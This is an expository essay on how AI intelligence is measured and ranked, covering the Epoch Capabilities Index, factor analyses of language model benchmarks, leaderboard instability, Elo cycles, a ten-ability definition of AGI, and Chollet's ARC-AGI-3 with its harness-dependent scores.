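In 2025 David Gamez proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's results in its "umwelts", a term from biology for the world as a particular creature perceives and acts in it. According to Chen, supporters of this approach hold that intelligence varies from one umwelt to another, much as a history teacher may discuss the past brilliantly but struggle with physics. Gamez also wants a single number, however, and says that to get it "results over all umwelts must be summed together".

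Gamez links intelligence to prediction and treats an AI system's accuracy at prediction as equivalent to its ability to achieve its goal. Chen replies that this may suit systems built for one job, but less clearly suits an agent that has several goals or can set new ones. Chen's objection that nobody can list or test every environment is also aimed at Gamez's sum.

Legg and Hutter have a good reply to part of this objection. They distinguish a definition from a test and compare intelligence with randomness. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but mathematicians can define randomness as the absence of any pattern. If they defined it by a fixed list of checks, someone could build a sequence that passed them all but had an obvious pattern. Similarly, a definition of intelligence can cover more environments than anyone could test.

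A test can also use a sample of environments, as an opinion poll uses a sample of voters. If researchers could draw environments at random in proportion to their weights, results from 10,000 of them would usually put an agent's estimated score within about 0.01 of the true value, which is close enough to separate A from B in the table.

Drawing the sample is difficult because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that this makes a practical test "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, in which people continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The test works on people, but they only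 have to spot patterns, while Legg and Hutter want agents to act and deal with the consequences.

Gamez's proposal would also need a rule for drawing umwelts and weighting them. An unweighted sum over infinitely many umwelts could be infinite for two agents of very different ability, in which case it would rank neither above the other.

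## Indices and leaderboards of AI models

Nobody can test an AI model in every computable environment, so researchers rank models on existing tests. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, usually covers one kind of work and a limited range of difficulty. GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. The much newer o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Researchers therefore have to combine benchmarks to compare models from different years.

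### How the Epoch index puts models on one scale

The research institute Epoch AI publishes one such combination, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* draws on 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles one from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula is

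expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
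| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is close to its difficulty level, but models far above that level all score close to 100%, and models far below it all score close to 0%. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range of ability.

To fit the formula, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer starts with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty for every benchmark, then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

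Many sets of numbers fit equally well. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch picks one set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

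The fit sets the weights in this index, so nobody chooses them by hand. Suppose one model scores 59% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and another scores 39% and 40%. The first has the higher average, 42% to 39.5%. But if we hold the slopes and difficulties fixed and estimate each model's capability by least squares, the first gets about 142 and the second about 143. The second ranks higher because it leads on ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, where a gap counts for more.

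The formula also can't represent crossing profiles, because with positive slopes, a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The discussion of the card puzzles divided a score into three parts. The formula keeps the ease of the setting and general ability but drops the fit between agent and setting, so it counts every real reversal as error. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model. They chose one for simplicity and wanted to see whether the results would be informative.

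### How well one number predicts

Ho and colleagues divided the scores into ten parts and predicted each part from a fit to the other nine (tenfold cross-validation). The formula accounted for 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The 86% somewhat overstates how well the index predicts scores, because part of it comes from knowing which benchmarks are hard. Within single benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for 71% of the variance on average, measured on scores already used in the fit.

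A typical miss of 10 points matters a lot when two models are close in capability but little when they are far apart. If two models have capabilities of 145 and 150, and their misses are independent and follow a bell curve, the stronger one will score higher about 96% of the time on ARC-AGI but only 76% of the time on WeirdML. With a gap of one point instead of five, the chance on WeirdML falls to 56%.

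The capability scores also predict a measure that was not among the 38 benchmarks. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to a given level. The scores accounted for 85% of the variance in these times, on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

Benchmark scores also correlate directly with one another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with medians of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Under the normal model, these correspond to concordance rates of about 77%, 80% and 75%, compared with about 65% for a typical pair of human tests.

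But benchmarks often compare models released years apart. Epoch warns that this raises the correlations, because models far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any test. If two benchmarks each correlate with release date at 0.85 and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.72. A buyer choosing between this month's models then couldn't use scores on one benchmark to predict scores on the other. Benchmarks probably have more in common than that, but a correlation of 0.73 across many years isn't enough to show it.

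### Factor analyses of models

Psychologists found g by factor analysis of people's test scores, and researchers began applying the same method to language models once there were enough of them to compare. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Burnell and colleagues, argued for the method. They analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension, the largest factor, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

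By contrast, Ilić and Gignac found in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in language models' scores on 12 tests, with an average loading of 0.81. One factor alone did not fit the data well enough, so they kept a smaller second factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

More recent studies have found even larger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers the creativity of 83 models in six domains.

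| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance, largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | – | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 81.5% |
| People, typical battery | – | Varied | 40–50% |

These shares are not strictly comparable, because the creativity study combined several results into one score per domain, which averages out noise and raises its share. Even so, one factor accounts for much more of the difference between models than between people.

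The creativity study also tested whether its factor was just general reasoning. After the researchers controlled for a measure of fluid reasoning, the factor still explained 76.8% of the variance, so they concluded that it was distinct from general reasoning. That conclusion seems premature. A model's age, its size and the effort its developers put into it could all raise creativity scores in every domain, and controlling for one measure of reasoning removes only part of their effect.

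In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in benchmark scores. He used principal component analysis on benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark he listed for it had a positive weight. His lower figure may partly reflect the narrower range of dates, though he also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

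The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. A colleague recognised it as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude models took the top five places on it, and GPT-5 came last.

Epoch AI followed this up in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) by computing separate indices for maths and software. Most generations of Claude score higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the maths index. The maths gap may be closing, as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within a point of their general score. A specialism that lasts for years can apparently shrink within a release or two.

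The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the studies' disagreement about the number of factors to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can find only the abilities that the tests cover, and psychologists took decades to assemble a suitably broad range of tests for people. AI systems may need a different range, much as children and adults need different tests.

### Why models' scores rise together

Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Human test scores are likewise consistent with either a single cause or Thomson's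 many elements.

Scale is the best-supported common cause. In the 29-model study, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Ho and colleagues compared models within the same Llama family, which share algorithms and data but differ in training compute. Ten times as much compute raised capability by about 0.4 units on their original scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. However, these findings don't show whether a larger network has more of one general ability or more room for many separate ones.

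Shared training data could have a similar effect. Companies train language models on collections of text that cover maths, law, cooking and many other subjects, so a better or larger collection can improve many scores at once, even if skill in one subject doesn't carry over to another.

Developers also aim at the same tests. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues compared models' scores on recent benchmarks that a major developer had reported in its own publicity with their scores on those that none had. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence that companies don't inflate particular scores. It isn't evidence against the contingent world, because a company that trains hard on coding in general will do better on every coding benchmark,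 reported or not.

Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. He thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though that training might turn out to help with other tasks too.

The two worlds differ most in new scenarios. In the deep world, a model that leads on today's benchmarks should also lead on a task that nobody trained for, while in the contingent world it could lose that lead. Burnham suggests testing this with something unusual, but outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual because they don't know what the models were trained on. One candidate is AA-Robotics-Sim, a test from November 2026 in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot.

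### GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, two leading models of September 2026, show how an index can treat a pair of models when each scores higher than the other on some tests. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for both.

| Test | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
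| FrontierMath Tier 4 (the hardest maths problems) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Average | 77.4% | 76.4% |

Fable scores higher on the exam, and Astra scores higher on the maths test. Astra is ahead by a point overall when the tests are weighted equally, but Fable leads if the exam counts for more than about 1.26 times as much as the maths.

Astra looks far stronger on the full list. It leads on all but the exam among the 15 capability tests for which OpenAI published both models' scores. If the other 14 tests counted equally, the exam would have to count more than 11 times as much as each of them to put Fable ahead. But OpenAI, one of the competitors, drew up the list. One of the tests is internal to OpenAI, and several cover coding, so adding up the scores would give coding a large weight that no one has argued for.

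An outside company, Artificial Analysis, combines its own selection of tests into an Intelligence Index. OpenAI's page gives scores from version 4.1.1, in which Fable led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both at 53. It also found that Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. A firm that pays for thousands of routine tasks therefore has a reason to prefer Astra, while one that needs answers to expert questions might pay more for Fable.

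Even when one model beats another on every test in a table, that result can depend on which tests were included and how they were run. In OpenAI's table, Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every capability test with scores for both, so it ranks higher under any positive weighting of those tests. But Artificial Analysis found Sol about 45 rating points ahead on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. It also found Sol ahead by 72% to 68% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark on which OpenAI had reported a narrow lead for Astra. OpenAI reported each model's best score at any level of effort, so the settings may explain the difference.

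Astra also leads Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on all six tests in OpenAI's table that have scores for both, so it ranks higher under any positive weighting of those tests. Its smallest lead, 0.3 points on DeepSWE, could easily be luck. Fable leads Gemini by seven points on the older Intelligence Index, even though it scores lower than Gemini on DeepSWE and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

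### When the tests change

The change from version 4.1.1 to version 4.3 affected other models too.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

Astra went from fourth of these five models to joint first in about a week, while the other four kept their order. The models were the same, though small differences in settings may have contributed. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis had added tests of office projects and of reasoning about long documents, dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models were all close to full marks, and given more weight to tests with secret questions. For version 4.3, it then upgraded a test of command-line work and added one of business workflows, and Astra came first on both.

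Each change had a good reason. A test that every leading model passes can't rank them, and companies can't train on questions they haven't seen. But the changes altered the models' order, and the index has kept changing. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models with their scores, warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

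Raschka also describes how a rating becomes a percentage. For one test, he subtracts 500 from the model's rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 90 rating points becomes 4.5 points out of 100. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the test's weight, just as marking the delivery round out of twenty did.

Automatic weights don't avoid the problem. Ho and colleagues point out that if a benchmark were split into two similar halves, their method would in effect count it twice, although the questions were the same. A simple average has the same flaw. If Humanity's Last Exam were split into two exams with unchanged scores, Fable would average 72.6% across the three tests and Astra 70.7%, whereas Fable trails by a point when the average covers only the two current tests.

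Ho and colleagues also repeated their estimate 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The estimated pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. The overall trend therefore holds up fairly well, but this is little evidence about the order of two models ranked next to each other, which a much smaller change could reverse.

### When a new rival changes the order

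Adding a model can also change the order of two others, even if their scores stay the same. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over five tests. P beats Q on three tests and loses on two, so P leads with an average rank of 1.4 to Q's 1.6. Then a third model, R, comes last on the three tests P won and between Q and P on the other two. P's average rank worsens to 1.8 while Q's stays at 1.6, so Q now leads.

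Combining several tests into one ranking of models raises the difficulty behind Arrow's theorem, with tests as voters and models as candidates. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied the theorem to leaderboards in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They found that the more the order of models differs between a leaderboard's tests, the more sensitive its ranking is to irrelevant changes. Leaderboards that cover the most varied scenarios are therefore the least stable, and those scenarios matter most to the argument that the traits of intelligence depend on the situation.

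The Epoch index uses the size of each score instead of ranks, but adding a model can still change the values of others. The index estimates model capabilities together with the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, so a new model can change the estimates for the benchmarks it took and, in turn, the estimated capabilities of other models. Epoch AI says that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed.

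### Head-to-head results and cycles

Some tests can't be scored by counting right answers. For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis has a panel of judges compare two models' work, then turns the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The difference between two models' ratings determines how often the higher-rated one should win. The scale needs a fixed point, so the company sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

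Elo ratings can't represent a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, all three get the same rating. Equal ratings predict that each model wins 50% of the time, which is wrong by 20 percentage points for every pair.

The ratings then depend on which other models compete. If B's developer releases two more models that play exactly like B, A usually beats three opponents and usually loses to one, so its average win rate is 60%. C's average falls to 40%, and each copy of B averages 50%. A now ranks first and C last, although the head-to-head results have not changed.

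In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), David Balduzzi and colleagues separated head-to-head results into a part that a single rating can represent and a cyclic part that it can't. They proposed giving each player extra numbers to describe the cyclic part, and a way of averaging results that ignores copies of a player. Two years later, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued that cycles in many games are most common among middling strategies and rarer among the very best and very worst.

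If language models follow the same pattern, cycles should rarely include both a very weak model and a very strong one, because the strong one clearly does better work. Models of similar strength could form a cycle if one wins by writing well, the next by checking facts and the third by laying out documents neatly. A leaderboard could reveal such cycles by publishing the results for every pair of models alongside the ratings.

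### What the fit says about other kinds of AI

Nearly all the evidence for one dominant factor comes from large language models. These models have similar designs, learn from similar text and come from companies that compete for the same customers, so a correlation found among them may not hold for other kinds of systems.

The rules for entering an index narrow the population further. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results to score a model, and Ho and colleagues left out systems that developers had heavily tuned for a single benchmark. These rules are reasonable for a fair comparison, but they also remove the agents most likely to break the pattern. AlphaFold has no score because it can predict the shape of a protein but can't answer a law question. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model could get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

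A small number of specialists can greatly reduce the correlation between tests. Suppose scores on two tests have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.75 among generalist models. If one model in ten is instead a specialist, two standard deviations above average on one test and two below on the other, with equal numbers strong on each test, the correlation across all models falls to about 0.21. A single score still ranks the generalists as well as it did before.

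The strong general factor may therefore be due largely to what developers have chosen to build. AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. If most AI systems were still like AlphaGo, a factor analysis would probably find little sign of a general factor. A new design that learned from experience in the physical world, and read very little, might have very different abilities from today's language models. Its scores on a few language benchmarks would then be a poor guide to its other abilities.

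## Scales that place machines beside people

An index such as Epoch's can show that one AI model is ahead of another, but not whether either is ahead of a person. Comparing machines with people requires a standard that applies to both. One proposal is to score machines on the abilities that psychologists test in people. Another is to measure how efficiently a person or a machine learns something new.

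### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which builds on John Carroll's 1993 hierarchy of abilities. It scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

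| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around fixed flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
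| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Retrieval includes avoiding invented facts. One question asks what strategy won Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. Neither model earned any points for avoiding invented facts.

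Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed exam. Anyone can test a model and mark its answers by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different scores. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so readers can infer little about later models from the published scores.

A standard version of the human theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical or sensory. They say they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and moving parts. This distinction is hard to draw, since they kept sight and hearing but left out touch and movement.

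*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that using an existing theory prevents people from quietly dropping an ability from the list after seeing a model fail at it. But the paper treats the weights and the adapted tests as later choices that people made specifically for AI. The theory lists memory and hearing as separate abilities but does not specify that each is worth a tenth of intelligence.

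### GPT-5 under other weights

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and on all 47 of their smaller parts, so no positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights only change how far each model seems to be from a person. For example, if only memory storage counted, both would score zero.

Reversals become possible when profiles cross. Suppose a third model, Even, gets half marks for every ability.

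| How the scores are combined | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal weights | 27% | 57% | 50% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and maths only | 60% | 97% | 50% |
| Memory storage 30%, the other nine share the rest | 21% | 44% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% | 50% |

GPT-5 leads Even until memory storage counts for more than about 21% of the total. Someone who wants an assistant to remember last week's work could easily give memory storage that much weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for a similar reason. An AI with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would score nine points for the two together, and he doubts that a system with no lasting memory counts as generally intelligent.

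Leaving an ability off the list is also a choice, because it gives that ability a weight of zero. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) assigns half of its generality score to sensing and movement. If GPT-5 got nothing for that half and kept its 57% for the other, its total would fall to 28.5%. A robot with full marks for sensing and movement and 10% for everything else would get 55%. On Hendrycks and colleagues' list, GPT-5 would score 57% and the same robot 10%.

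The last row of the table comes from a different objection. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. He replaces it with a family of averages,

score = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the score for one ability and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and at p = −1 a single very low score drags the result almost to zero. Fourati then averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% on his figures to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 stays ahead throughout, as a dominant model must.

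Fourati thinks 24% is more realistic, partly because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

His numbers also depend on what he substitutes for a score of zero, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. He uses a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, whereas one hundredth would give it about 39%. A billionth would give it about 8%, even though nobody could tell a model with a millionth of an adult's memory from one with a billionth.

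Human cases seem to me a more serious problem for Fourati's approach. A blind mathematician who gets nothing for visual processing and full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90% on the ordinary average, 25% on the geometric mean and about 38% on Fourati's combined measure. We wouldn't conclude that she lacked most of her general intelligence because she was blind. People can work around some weaknesses, while others, such as being unable to form new memories, limit them in nearly everything, and a formula that treats all ten abilities alike doesn't account for this difference.

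Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They call their weights one of many possible configurations, warn that the total score can mislead, and recommend publishing a model's whole profile. They give the example of an AI that scores 90% overall but cannot store memories, and so would have a form of amnesia.

Even the profile doesn't show how far a machine surpasses people at an ability, because each ability is worth at most ten points. GPT-5 gets ten for maths, and so does an adult who is merely good at it. The scale measures how much of a human profile a machine has matched, which is worth knowing, but it can't rank a machine above a person, however much better the machine is at calculus.

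### When a human test meets a machine

Comparing scores also assumes that a question tests the same ability in people and machines. Some of GPT-4's results cast doubt on that. It got full marks for writing but none for letter tasks such as naming the missing letter in "do_r". An adult who couldn't do that would probably struggle to write a paragraph. GPT-4 processes text in tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so it can write well without handling letters one by one. Its score on the letter tasks therefore largely reflects how the text was divided into tokens, rather than the basic literacy they would test in a person.

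Both models got full marks for remembering and updating short lists. A person has to hold the list in mind after hearing it, but a language model's input still contains it, so for the model the task is more like reading from a page.

Psychologists usually test people with lists of digits because those who do well on such tests tend to do well on other things, a pattern known as the positive manifold. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this reasoning to IQ tests. Language models can already score above the human average on them, but the link between such puzzles and wider abilities holds, at best, only for humans. Researchers would have to establish it separately for machines.

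The general factor in language models' scores doesn't settle whether models and people can be placed on the same scale, since it may only reflect the models' size and training data. Comparing answers to individual questions would give better evidence. If a question measures the same ability in people and models, then a person and a model with the same level of that ability should be equally likely to answer it correctly. Questions about letters would fail this check, since GPT-4 does much worse on this part of literacy than its writing would lead you to expect.

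A model may also have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording them and checking whether the model still scores as well. This would detect a model that had memorised the answers, but not one that solves the reworded questions using a different method from a person's.

Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of workarounds. A model with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time, and a model that recalls facts incorrectly can look them up. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of general ability. People use workarounds too. In a thought experiment that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998, and that Barack and Jaegle later took up, a man with Alzheimer's disease uses his notebook to find the museum. Whether the notebook should count depends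 on whether we want to know what he can remember or where he can get to.

### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet proposed a different kind of measure in 2019. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues. The measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how far it had to go beyond that experience.

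Skill alone doesn't count for much on this view, because a programmer can build it in and unlimited practice can buy it. A simplified formula for one task, with a fixed level of skill to reach, shows the idea:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems learn the same game equally well, and its difficulty is 40. X starts with 20 units of relevant knowledge and needs 20 units of practice, so its efficiency is 40/(20 + 20) = 1. Y starts with no relevant knowledge and needs 80 units of practice, so its efficiency is 40/80 = 0.5. By this measure, X seems twice as intelligent. But if each unit of prior knowledge counted as much as four units of practice, X's efficiency would be 40/(80 + 20) = 0.4, which is lower than Y's.

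So the measure itself has to weigh what a system starts with against what it picks up. It also needs weights for the tasks within its scope, since one system may learn games faster and another may learn languages faster. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it a contradiction that Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". But stating the scope is a strength in a ranking, because anyone who disagrees with the result can see which tasks it covers.

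Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the idea into practice. The first two versions are visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers tried to keep prior knowledge equal by relying only on basic notions that any player should have.

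The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, set a human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A machine loses marks for taking more actions than that, because extra actions mean it needed more experience to learn the game.

This baseline is stricter than it sounds because it leaves out everyone who gave up or got stuck. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people can solve each game, not that a typical person would score 100%.

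The action count also covers only part of Chollet's "experience", because it starts when the game starts. By then, a model has already learned from its enormous training data, and a person has spent years handling objects and, often, playing games. If that earlier experience helps, a low action count partly reflects it.

### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private set of these games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back.

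| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed the record when it grew too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than it did without the adapter at maximum effort.

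OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

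Given these figures, some of the failures covered in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* may have been failures of memory that the harness caused. The foundation studied the models' reasoning to find out why they failed, and described the games as testing skills that real-world tasks demand, including planning and adapting to something new.

ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they test different things. The standard one gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter tests a model with the memory features its maker designed for it.

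For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer to me on at least one point, regardless of OpenAI's score, because human players remembered what they had been thinking a move ago. Taking that memory away from a machine makes its task different from theirs. But a harness can also give a machine more than people had. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and planners for particular games. The human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its software.

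With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. People may still be cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than 1,000 completed games at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers, about $12.78 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed. The ranking therefore depends on whether we measure efficiency in moves or dollars, and Chollet's definition is closer to counting moves.

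Scores have continued to rise. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. In a separate competition for open-source systems, the winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The best entry on the older ARC-AGI-2 reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Competitors built their entries for these puzzles, so high scores need careful interpretation. A person who solves 91% of such puzzles can probably also follow a recipe and learn a card game, but a program that does so may not be able to.

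ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

### The case against one line

Both measures leave open whether animals, people and machines belong on a single scale. In 2017 Kelly argued that they do not. He said people usually picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius higher up and a future AI higher still. If that were right, he wrote, we could rank animals as different as a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, but nobody has evidence of such an order. He preferred to think of each mind as a mixture of many kinds of thinking. By his account, a squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but is unintelligent in other ways.

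From this he concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He predicted that machines would beat people at many things, but that no single machine would beat us at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. He noted that after two centuries of industry, machines as a group can run faster, lift more and cut better than we can, yet no one machine can do every physical task an average person does.

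The conclusion and the prediction need different evidence. Kelly's trade-offs might prevent anyone from building a machine that is better than people at everything. But if someone did build one, it would make sense to call it smarter than humans.

The philosopher Susan Schneider criticises the usual line for a different reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe her category of "savant" systems, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others. She counts chatbots among them. Schneider thinks AI may skip the stage of normal human performance that many writers expect before superintelligence, since developers would have to make some of a chatbot's abilities worse to match a human profile. People who wait for a human-like machine as a warning could therefore be caught off guard.

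Her warning is compatible with keeping the single line. A machine could reach the same total as a person with a very different mix of scores, just as GPT-5 and Even have similar totals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbers who pass the three-quarter mark of a mountain on different paths. They go further than Schneider by denying that this mountain has a definite summit or three-quarter mark.

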